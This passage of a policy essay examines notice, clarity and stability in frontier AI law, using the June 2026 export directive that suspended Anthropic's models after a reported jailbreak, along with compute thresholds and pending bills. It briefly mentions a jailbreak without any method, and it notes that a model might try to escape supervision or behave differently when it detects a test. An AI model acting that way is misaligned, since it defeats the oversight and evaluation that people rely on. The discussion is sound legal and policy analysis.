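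The order was aimed at foreigners, but because it gave no lead time, it cut off Americans as well. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the order took effect immediately and that the company could not reliably verify nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone. A few weeks' notice might have been enough to set up checks for business customers, though probably not for every member of the public. Customers had no warning either. The law firm Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026) pointed out that companies whose internal software called Fable could lose service even if all their staff were American.

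The government relaxed the order in two steps. A June 26 letter, quoted in Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026), let Anthropic supply Mythos 5 to a list of approved organisations and their foreign employees, and to its own foreign employees. Engadget's *US government allows Anthropic to redeploy its Mythos and Fable AI models* (2026) puts the number of organisations at around 100. Fable remained restricted, and Lutnick reserved the right to change the list "at any time".

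On June 30 Lutnick withdrew the licence requirement for both models. *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (Baran, 2026) lists the commitments the letter cited as grounds. Anthropic had agreed to look for security risks and report them, disclose malicious use, and work with the government on how it releases current and future models. The department kept the right to reimpose the requirement if Anthropic broke these commitments or circumstances changed. Anthropic had also trained a new filter that, by its account, blocks the reported technique more than 99 percent of the time. Fable returned on July 1.

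### What kinds of notice were missing

Anthropic clearly had no lead time, but it is harder to decide whether it had notice of the rule. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 lets the Commerce Department restrict exports of sensitive technology. The department can privately send a single company an "is informed" letter, which tells the company that it now needs a licence for some transaction. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive* (2026) notes that the department has used such letters fairly regularly to restrict sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to China, so Anthropic could have known that the power existed. The Act seems at first to meet Raz's condition that a durable general rule should authorise individual orders.

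It would have been much harder to foresee that the power reached conversations with a chatbot. Under the regulations, giving technology to a foreigner inside the United States counts as an export only if someone "releases" the technology. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* notes that the department said in 2016 that potential access alone is not a release, and that it has classed cloud computing as a service outside the regulations. A user of Fable sees the model's answers but never its weights, the learned numbers that make up the model. The government could reply that a rival can train a copy on enough of those answers (distillation). The essay argues that this reply would probably fail, because the regulations do not treat handing over a finished program as a release, even though an engineer can, with much effort, reconstruct the source code from it.

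Recent policy had also pointed away from mandatory controls on AI models. In May 2025 the department rescinded the rule that would have created an export category for model weights. The executive order on voluntary testing came out on June 2, 2026, ten days before the directive. Frazier conceded in the Cato Institute critique that some scholars had predicted the use of export controls against AI models, but those predictions were a poor substitute for a published rule. Anthropic had notice that officials held a broad power but very little indication of what they thought it covered.

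The White House maintains that it warned Anthropic. According to Axios' *They screwed us* (2026), officials said they had first threatened export controls about two weeks earlier, after learning that a foreign organisation with ties to the Chinese Communist Party had access to Mythos. A source close to Anthropic replied that the company had ended that access without being threatened. Even on the White House's version, the threat concerned who Anthropic's customers were, so the company would not have learned from it that a jailbreak in a different product could lead to the same penalty.

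Anthropic got some notice of the action, though accounts differ on how much. Nolan (2026), in *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down*, reports that David Sacks, a White House AI adviser, said officials asked Amodei to fix the jailbreak or withdraw the model and that Amodei refused. The source close to Anthropic denied that the company had refused to resolve the problem. Both sides agree that they talked on Friday, and Amodei used the calls to argue that the bypass was narrow. The calls were a hearing of a sort, but Anthropic had only an afternoon to answer an unwritten charge, and the officials who heard its answer were the same ones making the charge.

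### The case for speed

The officials had serious reasons to hurry. Once someone finds a jailbreak, anyone who learns of it can use it immediately. A week's notice of the shutdown would have given attackers a week to use the model and a strong hint about what to look for. An official quoted in Axios' *Scoop* (2026) said the model had to stay locked down until the government had strengthened its own defences, perhaps within a few weeks. Nolan also cites a report by the news site Semafor that the government suspected a Chinese-linked group had already used the jailbreak. Semafor could not establish the basis for the suspicion, and Anthropic said the White House had never raised Chinese access in their conversations.

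All of this depends on the jailbreak giving attackers something they could not easily get elsewhere. Anthropic later tested whether eight other models could reproduce the one working attack in Amazon's report, and all of them could, including its own small model Haiku 4.5. The company had an obvious interest in that result, but it also says that researchers at CAISI tested the old and new safeguards and agreed that both were extremely strong. Jeffrey Kessler, head of the Commerce Department's export control bureau, told a House committee that the order rested on the government's own evaluation of the risk and "wasn't based on a phone call", according to S&P Global (2026).

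Officials could not know that Friday afternoon how the later tests would turn out, so it may have been reasonable to act first. But urgency justifies only skipping lead time and shortening the talks. It doesn't explain why the letter gave no reason, since Anthropic had already seen a demonstration of the jailbreak and a written explanation to the company would not have helped an attacker. Nor does it explain why the letter applied "until further notice", when it could have expired after a week unless Lutnick renewed it with reasons.

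The directive also left every other developer without a rule. The rest of the industry learned of an apparently binding requirement from an anonymous administration official, who told Axios that any model at or above the level of Mythos would have to go through the administration before release. Kessler later said that companies now knew his bureau had "tools at our disposal" if they did not follow the voluntary process in the June order. This approach resembles Rex's habit of settling disputes one at a time. Other developers could infer that a jailbreak in a very capable model might lead to an export order, but not how serious the jailbreak had to be or whether the government had simply singled out Anthropic.

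### New rules and old models

Lawmakers sometimes apply a new rule to something a company has already done. The US Constitution forbids retroactive criminal laws. Congress can make civil laws retroactive, but courts assume it did not mean to unless it said so clearly. An agency can issue a retroactive rule only if Congress has expressly allowed it. In *Landgraf v. USI Film Products* (1994), the Supreme Court judged retroactivity by whether a law "attaches new legal consequences to events completed before its enactment". It added that a law is not retroactive just because it upsets someone's plans, as a new gambling ban would for a person who had already started building a casino.

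A developer trains a model over several months, releases it later and may run it for years, so a new rule can arrive at any of these stages. Whether the rule is retroactive depends on which of these acts it regulates.

Suppose a developer finishes training a model in March, at a cost of $500 million, using 6 × 10^25 operations. The safety law at that time covers only models above 10^26 operations. In June the legislature lowers the threshold to 5 × 10^25, with effect from September 1. The developer plans to release the model in October. The new law could then do any of these things:

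1. It could fine the developer for training the model without a permit. Nobody needed a permit in March, so the fine is plainly retroactive.
2. It could require a safety report before any release after September 1. This is prospective, and the developer has the whole summer to write the report.
3. It could allow a release only if the developer shows results from tests run at intervals during training. The release is still in the future, but unless the developer happened to save earlier versions of the model, it can no longer run the tests. The requirement looks prospective and works almost exactly like a retroactive one. It also fails Fuller's test of feasibility.
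4. It could ban the release of any model above the new threshold. Like the ban on gambling, this is prospective, and the developer may lose most of its $500 million.

The law damages the developer's plans most in the fourth case, even though it is not retroactive there. Three months of lead time do not help much, because the developer has already spent the money. Only an exemption for existing models, often called a grandfather clause, would protect the investment.

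Models already in use raise a further problem. If the developer had released its model in April and still ran it on its own servers, the legislature could treat each day of service as a new act and apply the law from September 1. If the developer had instead published the weights for anyone to download, an order to take back the copies would require the impossible. The June directive was not strictly retroactive, because it penalised nothing that Anthropic had done between June 9 and June 12 and restricted access only from then on.

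The July version of the FRONTIER Act, which Rep. Trahan has since revised, defined a frontier developer as a company that "has trained, or initiated training of" a model above 10^26 operations, according to a summary from her office (Office of Rep. Trahan, 2026). It would therefore have covered a company that trained such a model in 2025. This isn't retroactive as long as the duties apply only to future conduct, because the earlier training only determines who has to comply. The threshold also counted any later "substantial modification", so a model trained with 9 × 10^25 operations before the law passed would exceed it if the developer then used another 2 × 10^25 to modify the model. The developer could foresee this and choose not to modify it.

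The EU AI Act's duties for general-purpose models began on August 2, 2025, but the Act gave providers of models already on the market until August 2, 2027 to comply. The extra time is generous to companies that had invested under the old law, but it also means that for two years a provider could owe fewer precautions for an older model than for an otherwise identical new one.

### Lead times and the good-cause exception

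Under the Administrative Procedure Act, a US federal agency must generally publish a rule at least 30 days before it takes effect. The Congressional Review Act of 1996 extends this minimum to 60 days for major rules, roughly those with an annual economic effect of $100 million or more. These requirements bind only agencies, so Congress can choose any start date for a statute.

An agency can skip the 30 days if it finds "good cause" and publishes its reason with the rule. A separate good-cause exception lets it skip public comment when that would be "impracticable, unnecessary, or contrary to the public interest". Agencies must justify a claim of emergency. In *Jifry v. FAA* (2004), the federal appeals court in Washington accepted that the threat of another terrorist attack using aircraft justified skipping public comment on new rules for revoking the certificates of pilots whom officials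 considered a security threat. In *Sorenson Communications v. FCC* (2014), the same court rejected a telecoms regulator's claim that one of its funds was about to run out of money, because the regulator had made no findings to support it.

None of this protected Anthropic. The 30-day delay applies to general rules, but Lutnick's letter was addressed to one company. The Export Control Reform Act also exempts export controls from most of the Administrative Procedure Act, including its main provisions on rulemaking and judicial review. The government therefore never had to show good cause for its haste.

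A licensing law for AI models might work differently. Unless Congress wrote in a similar exemption, the Administrative Procedure Act's general rules for federal licences would normally require the regulator to tell a developer in writing what it had done wrong, and give it a chance to comply, before starting proceedings to suspend its licence. The Act makes an exception when "public health, interest, or safety requires otherwise", which an AI safety regulator could invoke in almost any important case.

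The laws passed so far have given developers of new frontier models between about three months and a year to prepare.

| Measure | Announced | Takes effect | Lead time |
|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | Signed September 29, 2025 | January 1, 2026 | About 3 months |
| New York RAISE Act | Amended March 27, 2026 | January 1, 2027 | About 9 months |
| EU AI Act, duties for new general-purpose models | In force August 1, 2024 | August 2, 2025 | 1 year |
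| SAFE AI Act (discussion draft) | Not enacted | Most measures after 18 months | 18 months |
| June 2026 export directive | June 12, 2026 | Immediately | None |

The longest notice period in the table is in the SAFE AI Act, one of the strictest bills, which Congress has not passed. Representatives Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy and Don Beyer published an outline on November 19, 2026, and a discussion draft followed. Most of the bill's measures would take 18 months to start, according to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026). The government would presumably need some of that time to hire evaluators and write tests before anyone could comply. Still, a developer that released a frontier model every six months could release three before most of the law applied. Officials can move much faster when they want to. The same article, dated December 4, reports that a White House task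 force had given frontier developers until December 31 to hire external safety auditors.

### Is notice neutral?

Requiring notice of a rule is close to neutral between strict and lax regulation. A strict legislature has as much reason as a lax one to tell developers what it wants, because most companies can't obey a rule they haven't heard of. The case for lead time also seems neutral, since both sides can accept that a company deserves a chance to adapt. They will disagree about how long it should be because they have different views on risk.

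Suppose one legislator thinks that unregulated frontier models carry a 1-in-1,000 chance each month of a disaster costing $1 trillion, and that a new law would halve the chance. Each month of advance notice then costs $500 million in expected harm. For a colleague who puts the monthly chance at 1 in 1,000,000, the cost is $500,000. If an extra month saves developers $20 million in rushed work and abandoned projects, the first legislator wants the law to start at once and the second wants to wait. Both value the companies' reliance on existing law at $20 million, so they would have to agree on how dangerous the models are before they could agree on a start date.

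The numbers are invented, but the trade-off is real, and for some models it is worse than in the calculation. A developer may hurry to release a model before a new law takes effect. If the model runs on the developer's own servers, the law can still apply to it from the first day, but if the developer has published the weights, nobody can recall them. A legislature could respond by giving short notice for publishing weights and long notice for everything else. That seems sensible as risk management, but it would place most of the burden on companies that publish their models, which is a substantive choice about the industry.

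A requirement of reasonable lead time also delays strict laws more than mild ones, since a company can write a report in weeks but may need a year to prepare for a new testing regime. The Administrative Procedure Act's 30-day rule favors looser regulation more explicitly, because it does not apply to a rule that "relieves a restriction". An agency can loosen a safety rule overnight but normally has to wait a month to tighten one. The exception exists because a company needs no time to get used to more freedom, but other people might. Because the usual idea of lead time is to protect people who relied on being allowed to do something, it mostly ignores people who relied on others being forbidden to do it. Officials wanted Fable locked down while they strengthened the government's computer systems, and a hospital or a power company could have used the same weeks to strengthen its own. Such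 organizations might need notice before the restrictions end.

Defenders of notice can reply that a legislature may also announce the exceptions in advance. A statute could give developers 18 months to prepare for ordinary duties and let the regulator act within hours in a defined emergency. The sponsors of the SAFE AI Act plan something like this. *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026), from the office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, describes a "targeted emergency authority" to stop models that pose "a serious and immediate danger". Anthropic has circulated a draft bill with a more exact trigger. According to TechSpot's *Anthropic wants AI models blocked only if they threaten over $1 billion* (2026), the bill would let the government block a model only if it threatened more than $1 billion in damage or more than 50 deaths or serious injuries. These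 figures are close to those in California's SB 53.

The reply is right about notice of the rule. Either bill would also have improved the handling of the June case by making officials decide whether the jailbreak met a stated test. But the two tests could easily give different answers. Officials who believed Chinese hackers were already using Fable would probably have found "a serious and immediate danger". Under the other test, they would have struggled to show that a technique for finding a few minor software flaws threatened $1 billion in damage.

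The choice of trigger determines how much danger to tolerate until the ordinary procedure is complete. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, objects that Anthropic's draft arguably makes it legally harder to stop a dangerous model than it is today. That may well be true, but it would be true of almost any emergency power with real limits, since the government can now try to stop a model with an unexplained letter. The objection matters only if the trigger is too narrow, and people who disagree about the risk will disagree about which triggers are too narrow.

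Announcing an exception in advance also gives the company no extra warning of an emergency order. The company still loses its model within hours, and its customers lose their service. A statute can soften this by requiring written reasons within a day or two and by making the order lapse unless the regulator renews it. Both safeguards would reduce safety very little, so supporters of strict and lax regulation could probably agree on them more easily than on what should trigger the exception.

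The emergency power also needs a start date, which the announcement from Jacobs, Maloy and Beyer does not give. If the power began 18 months after enactment, along with most of the draft's other measures, the government would have to respond to any emergency before then with the tools it used in June. If it began on the day the president signed the bill, developers would have no time to prepare for the most drastic duty, despite having 18 months to prepare for the routine ones.

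## Clarity

A law is clear to the extent that a developer can tell in advance whether what it plans to do is lawful. This requires words with a settled meaning and facts that the developer can find out before it acts. For example, the rule "No model may score above 80 percent on the government's hacking test" has a precise meaning, but a developer learns its model's score only after training, when it has already spent most of the money. The rule is therefore much clearer about whether a developer may release a model than about whether it may train one.

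A law can be clear even if it is long or strict. A thirty-page schedule of tests can be clear, and so can a total ban. A broad law can also be clear, though its opponents often call it vague.

### What American courts require

Under the US Constitution's guarantee of due process, courts will strike down a law as "void for vagueness" if ordinary people have to guess what it forbids, or if it guides officials so little that they can enforce it as they please. In *Connally v. General Construction Co.* (1926), the Supreme Court struck down an Oklahoma statute that made state contractors pay at least the "current rate" of wages in the "locality". Wages varied between employers, nobody knew how far a locality extended, and a contractor who guessed wrong committed a separate offence each day.

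Courts tolerate more vagueness when a law regulates business and carries civil penalties. In *Village of Hoffman Estates v. Flipside* (1982), the Supreme Court upheld an Illinois village's rule that shops needed a licence to sell items "designed or marketed for use with illegal cannabis or drugs". The Court reasoned that businesses can be expected to read the law when they plan, and can often ask the authorities what it means. It also reasoned that civil penalties do less damage than criminal ones if a company misreads the law. The Court kept its strictest test for laws that might deter people from exercising constitutional rights such as free speech, because people who are unsure what a law forbids will also avoid things it allows.

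This reasoning fits frontier developers well, since they have large legal departments and regular contact with officials. The vagueness doctrine probably does little to stop California from fining one over a "foreseeable and material risk." That could change if courts treated a model's output as its developer's speech. Justice Neil Gorsuch has also questioned the easier test for civil laws, arguing in *Sessions v. Dimaya* (2018) that many civil penalties are harsher than criminal ones, though no other justice joined that part of his opinion. An order to withdraw a model worth hundreds of millions of dollars would be a good example of such a penalty.

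*Johnson v. United States* (2015) is the most useful case on the word "risk". A federal statute lengthened sentences for people whose earlier crimes presented a "serious potential risk of physical injury to another". The Court struck this clause down because judges had to imagine a typical version of each crime and estimate how dangerous it was. It saw no similar problem with laws that apply a phrase like "substantial risk" to what someone actually did. A civil power to block models that pose an "unacceptable risk" would therefore probably survive, at least if officials applied it to a particular model they had tested. A law based on what a model's abilities might eventually lead to looks more like the clause in *Johnson*.

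The Constitution requires little clarity in business regulation, so a legislature that wants developers to be able to plan must choose to make its rules clearer than that.

### When precision is worth the cost

In "Rules versus Standards" (1992), the legal economist Louis Kaplow analyzed when lawmakers should specify in advance what a law requires. On his account, lawmakers settle what a rule requires before anyone acts, while a court or agency settles what a standard requires afterwards, so people have to predict how it will be applied. A rule therefore takes more work to write than a standard, but less work each time someone has to follow or apply it.

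If a rule costs more to write than a standard but saves money each time it applies, it is cheaper overall once the total savings exceed the extra cost of writing it. Traffic law applies billions of times, so setting numerical speed limits is worthwhile. Suppose a precise test for dangerous hacking skills would cost $30 million to develop and save $500,000 in legal advice and disputes for each model. It would pay for itself after 60 models. If five developers each released three frontier models a year, that would take four years, and the test would probably be out of date long before then.

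This seems to favour standards for frontier AI. But Kaplow also considered people who guess wrong about what a standard requires, and in frontier AI their mistakes may matter far more than lawyers' fees. If a precise rule stopped one developer from training a $500 million model that it could never lawfully release, it would have saved many times its own cost.

Kaplow also pointed out that lawmakers can write complex rules as well as simple ones. Critics who say that rules catch harmless cases and miss harmful ones are usually comparing a simple rule with a complex standard. President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, since revoked, added a little complexity to its reporting rule by setting the threshold at 10^26 operations for most models but 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological data.

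### Three models, three tests

Compute thresholds are the most popular precise rules in AI law. *Legal Considerations for Defining “Frontier Model”*, a paper from the Institute for Law & AI, explains that they are appealing because regulators can measure and verify training compute fairly easily, developers can estimate it before training starts, and models trained with more of it tend to be more capable.

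A common estimate of the operations needed to train a model is six times its number of weights times the number of tokens (words and word fragments) in its training data. A model with 400 billion weights and 40 trillion tokens takes about 9.6 × 10^25 operations, just below California's threshold of 10^26. Another two trillion tokens would put it over. SB 53 counts later fine-tuning, but it is less clear whether it counts the operations a second model used to write the training data.

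The larger problem is that compute is only a proxy for capabilities, and capabilities are only a proxy for risk. Imagine three models:

- Ash took 2 × 10^25 operations to train and has dangerous cyber skills.
- Birch took 3 × 10^26 and has no dangerous skills.
- Cedar took only 5 × 10^24 but has dangerous skills.

The table applies three tests to them. Anthropic's June 2026 proposal also has a revenue test, which the table ignores.

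| Test | Ash | Birch | Cedar |
|---|---|---|---|
| More than 10^26 operations (SB 53) | Missed | Wrongly covered | Missed |
| More than 10^25 operations (Anthropic's proposal) | Rightly covered | Wrongly covered | Missed |
| "Unacceptable risk", judged perfectly | Rightly covered | Rightly left alone | Rightly covered |

California's threshold misclassifies all three models, and the lower one misclassifies two. The standard looks much better only because the table assumes that evaluators make no mistakes. If they noticed dangerous skills 80 percent of the time and wrongly reported them in 10 percent of harmless models, they would classify all three correctly only about 58 percent of the time (0.8 × 0.9 × 0.8). Developers would also have to train their models before learning how the standard classified them, whereas under either threshold they could calculate this beforehand. However, these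 three models are unusually hard for a threshold to classify, because real models with dangerous skills are more often large.

The harm done when a threshold wrongly covers Birch depends on what the law then requires. SB 53 requires Birch's developer to publish some documents, while a ban would take away a harmless and perhaps very valuable model. Nobody knows that Birch is harmless until someone tests it, either. A threshold can therefore work better for choosing which models to test than for choosing which to ban.

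Under Anthropic's proposal, the threshold determines which AI systems are tested. Outside experts would test Ash and Birch but not Cedar, and the government could block Ash and leave Birch alone. The drawback is that the developers of Ash and Birch would not know in advance whether they would pass, though they would know that they faced a test.

To cover Cedar, a law must reach small models, which usually makes it less clear. SB 1047, California's vetoed bill, used both approaches at different stages. A May 2024 version covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations, and also any model trained with enough compute that it "could reasonably be expected to have similar or greater performance" to a 2024 model above that threshold. This might eventually have covered Ash, and perhaps Cedar, but developers would have had to predict how their models' performance would compare.

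After opponents objected that the bill would stifle innovation, legislators removed the performance test and added a cost test, so that the bill covered only models that took more than 10^26 operations and more than $100 million to train. These changes made the bill clearer but narrower. As computing got cheaper, more and more large models would have cost less than $100 million and fallen outside the law, and only a new statute could have changed that figure. The EU kept a more flexible test, under which the European Commission can designate a model like Cedar after weighing seven criteria, including its benchmark results and number of users. This flexibility makes the law harder to evade but also harder to predict.

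### When a proxy stops tracking its purpose

A legal threshold can become less effective even if its wording stays the same. Governance misspecification occurs when a legal rule relies on a measurable proxy that stops tracking the purpose lawmakers intended.

Technical progress can cause this. If better algorithms cut the compute needed for a given ability by two-thirds each year, a model in 2026 would need only 1.1 × 10^25 operations to match a 2024 model trained with 10^26. By 2027 it would need 3.7 × 10^24, which is less than Cedar used. Developers can also cause it. A company whose planned model would take 9.6 × 10^25 operations has a good reason to stop there and improve the model in other ways, such as by letting it reason for longer before it answers.

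In the 1990s, American export controls defined a supercomputer by how many millions of theoretical operations it could perform per second. Ordinary commercial machines soon passed the limit, and the Clinton administration had to revise it repeatedly. Eventually the measure itself became obsolete, which revising the limit could not fix, and for several years the controls were, as *Legal Considerations for Defining “Frontier Model”* puts it, "ineffective at best".

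Exporters could still read the definition and work out whether they needed a licence, even as the controls failed. Clarity therefore does not prevent misspecification, and may even make it worse, because a company that knows exactly what a rule covers can more easily avoid it.

Some AI governance researchers have proposed that legislators begin with broad principles, such as a duty to make AI systems safe and secure. Regulators would closely supervise how each developer complied, while urgently building their own expertise. As they learned which precautions worked, they would replace the principles with specific rules, such as a set protocol for testing dangerous capabilities. The researchers argue that writing detailed rules too early will lock in the wrong practices and encourage developers to comply mechanically. Their argument assumes that the risks are changing quickly and that developers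 are currently best placed to invent new precautions.

The plan fits Kaplow's account, because frontier models are few and good rules for them would take a lot of work to write now. But it is uncomfortable for the rule of law, because developers would face the vaguest duties in the early years, when regulators knew least about how to apply them. Nothing in the plan forces an agency to give up its discretion once it has learned enough to write rules. A statute could help by making the regulator publish its reasoning each time it decides whether a developer has met a principle. Other developers could then rely on those decisions, and the standard would become more like a rule with each decision.

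### The wording of current proposals

Several proposals from 2026 depend on terms that nobody has yet defined precisely. Khan (2026), in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, reviewed each provision of OpenAI's June blueprint for a federal law and found that it never defines "severe risk". The blueprint's duty to evaluate models, whistleblower protections and liability rules all depend on that term. The blueprint lists the types of risk it covers: cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction, loss of control, misalignment (a model pursuing aims its developer did not intend) and "progress towards RSI" (recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems). But it does not indicate how large a risk must be to count as severe.

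Congress could borrow the figures in SB 53, which the blueprint treats as a foundation. Those figures would help a developer more than an employee deciding whether to report a worry about an unreleased model. The employee cannot easily tell whether the danger amounts to 50 deaths, and could lose their job by guessing wrong. Protecting anyone who reasonably believed the risk was severe would probably work better than a tighter definition.

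The blueprint would also require companies to report every "critical safety incident", and Khan expects a long fight over what that term means. In 2022, Congress passed a law on reporting cyberattacks against critical infrastructure, and four years later the government had still not settled which incidents companies must report.

Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, outlined legislation that would, among other things, make a company wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. The trigger, which Lifland (2026) quotes in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, is "a frontier AI model with significantly greater capabilities". The waiting period is a number, but the trigger has no stated baseline. If the baseline is the company's previous model, a developer could make ten successive improvements of 5 percent each,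 none of them significant, and end up with a model 63 percent better than the one it started with.

The other half of the rule is no clearer. During the wait, the company could not use the new model to "enhance the capabilities" of future ones. Amodei points out that companies have for years used AI for mundane jobs such as writing code to filter data. He wants to draw a line somewhere between such jobs and full self-improvement. But better-filtered data also makes the next model more capable, so even writing that code could break the rule.

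These definitions would determine how strict the policy is. Lifland, of the forecasting group AI Futures Project, estimates that a 60-to-90-day wait would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months. The estimate assumes that the wait applies to every incremental improvement, which Lifland calls generous. If the wait applied only to occasional large jumps, the delay would presumably be shorter.

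Amodei would also let the government block models that "present an unacceptable risk to the public", under a "well-defined administrative process" meant to prevent arbitrary and secret decisions. Lifland supports the power but thinks that contested judgments "seem intractable to avoid" while the science of risk assessment is so immature. That seems right, because a good process can make officials listen to a developer and explain their decisions, but the developer still won't know beforehand how much risk they will accept.

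The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced in September, is the strictest of these proposals and has some of the vaguest wording. Their summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, says superintelligence includes any system with abilities that "match or exceed human cognitive performance and capabilities across a broad range" of tasks. The definition does not specify which humans, and a system that matches a typical adult is very different from one that matches the best expert in every field.

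The bill also forbids anyone to develop, possess, fund or deploy a system with even one "superintelligence precursor characteristic". Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026) quotes the definition, which covers any characteristic that "could lead to" superintelligence. The first of the six characteristics listed in the bill is the ability to "automate or greatly accelerate" AI research. The sponsors stated in their press release that today's models "can automate research to build smarter AI". Reason, a libertarian magazine, concludes that the bill would outlaw the leading models already in use.

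That conclusion may well be correct, but it is an objection to the bill's breadth rather than its clarity. If the best current models plainly have a forbidden trait, their developers can tell that the bill applies. The bill is less clear about weaker systems. A coding assistant that makes researchers 20 percent faster accelerates their work, but reasonable people could disagree about whether it does so "greatly". The phrase "could lead to" is even vaguer, because anyone applying it has to imagine a chain of future inventions, much as judges had to imagine typical crimes before *Johnson*.

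A court would also examine this bill more strictly than SB 53, because reckless violations would be crimes. The sponsors could fix much of the problem by deleting "could lead to" and attaching a test to each of the six traits. The ban would then be much clearer and almost as severe.

### Standards that developers write

California and New York require each large developer to follow its own published framework, rather than defining safety themselves. This rule is clear to the developer but only as strict as the developer chooses. Anthropic supported such state laws, but its CEO, Dario Amodei, wrote in June that transparency alone was "no longer sufficient".

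OpenAI's blueprint would extend this model nationwide and add yearly independent audits. Khan objects that a developer would write the framework, report on its own compliance, and choose what to leave out of the published version. The auditor would check whether the company had kept its promises, but not whether they were good enough.

Even a company's own promise can be hard to apply. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, its main statement of safety commitments, includes a threshold for "dramatically accelerated progress due to AI". Cotra (2026) explains in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that Anthropic meets this threshold when it observes or expects progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to the research, and AI automation is a plausible cause. In early November, Anthropic disclosed in a securities filing that it "may imminently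 meet" the threshold. Cotra read a report on the company by METR, the nonprofit evaluator where she works, and concluded that Anthropic had apparently met it already.

METR estimated that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, with an uncertainty range of roughly 1.3 to 3 times (Mowshowitz 2026, *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*). An estimate this uncertain cannot show whether a company has passed a threshold of "twice as fast", however exact that threshold sounds. Anthropic and METR could also choose different starting periods for the comparison. To enforce a promise like this one, a state's lawyers would have to prove that a company had exceeded a threshold that the company set and mostly measures itself.

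Enforcement may also make developers' promises less precise. An attorney general can more easily prove in court that a developer exceeded an exact limit than that it lacked "appropriate safeguards," so careful lawyers will advise their clients to write vaguer frameworks. A legislature could counter this by specifying which questions a framework must answer and in what units, leaving only the precautions to the developer.

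### Does clarity favour some risks over others?

Legislators can write strict laws clearly, as the hypothetical ban on very large training runs showed, but they can't write equally clear laws about dangers that are much harder to measure. Testers can assess hacking skills by giving a model a hundred programs and counting how many it breaks into. To assess loss of control, they would need to know how a model behaves when it has a real chance to escape supervision, and it may behave differently if it detects a test. Khan finds no accepted way to measure either loss of control or self-improvement. Tests for cyber and weapons risks are also unsettled, but less so, and the difference is large enough to affect what Congress can write this year.

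A legislature that insists on clear triggers will tend to regulate hacking and weapons first and leave loss of control for later. This suits people who mainly fear what criminals and terrorists will do with AI, but people who think uncontrolled AI is the greater danger would get a clear law about what they see as the lesser one. The demand for clarity therefore favours some safety advocates over others, as well as favouring lighter regulation.

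Better drafting can reduce this bias. Narayanan, a computer scientist at Princeton, argues that the "closed-loop process" of AI improving itself without people is easier to regulate than compute, superintelligence or harm. A law could require a named employee to approve each training run that an AI system proposes, and an inspector could check the records without measuring anyone's rate of progress. The rule would be clear, but it could easily become misspecified, because an employee could comply by approving 500 runs a day without reading the proposals.

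Legislators could also regulate AI models because they are unfamiliar. The US Environmental Protection Agency keeps a list of known chemicals, and under the Toxic Substances Control Act any substance not on the list counts as new and needs clearance. *Legal Considerations for Defining “Frontier Model”* considers a similar approach to AI, with special rules for models that regulators do not yet understand. Such rules would cover dangers that nobody has learned to test for. But somebody would still have to decide how different a model must be to count as new, because every new model differs a little from the last and has no equivalent of a chemical formula to identify it.

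Defenders of clarity can fairly answer the charge of bias by pointing out that a vague law merely moves the choice of which risks to accept from elected legislators, who would have had to argue about it in public, to officials who may never have to explain it. If a statute forbids "unacceptable" risks, an official has to decide whether a small and unmeasured chance of losing control of an AI system is acceptable. A relaxed official will ignore that chance, and a worried one may block every new model.

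Vague laws are not neutral, as the reply shows, but neither are clear ones. Clear rules predictably leave out whatever nobody can measure, while the effect of vague rules depends on the opinions of whoever runs the agency. Someone who fears loss of control above all might reasonably prefer vague rules and accept the risk of relying on officials. Clear rules also let the people who design the tests decide part of what gets regulated. As Khan writes, "Whoever defines the RSI benchmark defines what counts as dangerous", and OpenAI's blueprint proposes that the government develop that benchmark with the developers.

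Both sides could more easily agree to give developers a right to a ruling in advance. American taxpayers can ask the Internal Revenue Service for a written ruling on a transaction before they carry it out. A developer could similarly describe a planned model and get a binding decision before spending the money. This would give the developer most of the clarity it needs, even under a standard as vague as "unacceptable risk". The agency could be strict or lax, as long as it answered clearly.

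The right would work best for releases, when the agency can examine a finished model. Before training, the agency could often say only that the developer may train the model and may release it if it passes certain tests. For loss of control, nobody yet knows which tests to name, so the agency would have to either refuse permission or let the developer train the model without knowing what it would later have to prove.

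## Stability

A law is stable if it stays the same long enough for people to plan around it. Fuller included stability on his list, but he did not mean that laws should never change. A government can help people plan by leaving a rule alone, or by changing it only through a procedure that everybody knows. For example, the US Federal Reserve sets interest rates through a committee that holds eight scheduled meetings a year and may change the rate at any of them. Borrowers know who will set next year's rate and when, even though they cannot know what it will be.

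A rule can also be stable even though the procedure for changing it is not. If a minister could repeal a safety law with one phone call, the law may give developers little to rely on, even if it has gone unchanged for decades.

### Planning a training run

Suppose a developer can spend $500 million on a year-long project to build a model that it expects to bring in $800 million, and current law allows the release. If there is a probability *p* that the law will change during that year and forbid the release, the expected revenue is (1 − *p*) × $800 million, and the project loses money on average once *p* exceeds 37.5 percent. Enough doubt about next year's law can therefore stop the project even if current law is very lax.

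Unstable rules also weaken the incentive to spend on safety. A developer has less reason to build a $50 million testing laboratory for this year's rule if next year's rule will probably require different tests. People who want strict regulation therefore have their own reason to value stability, although those who want frontier training to stop altogether may welcome instability because it deters investors.

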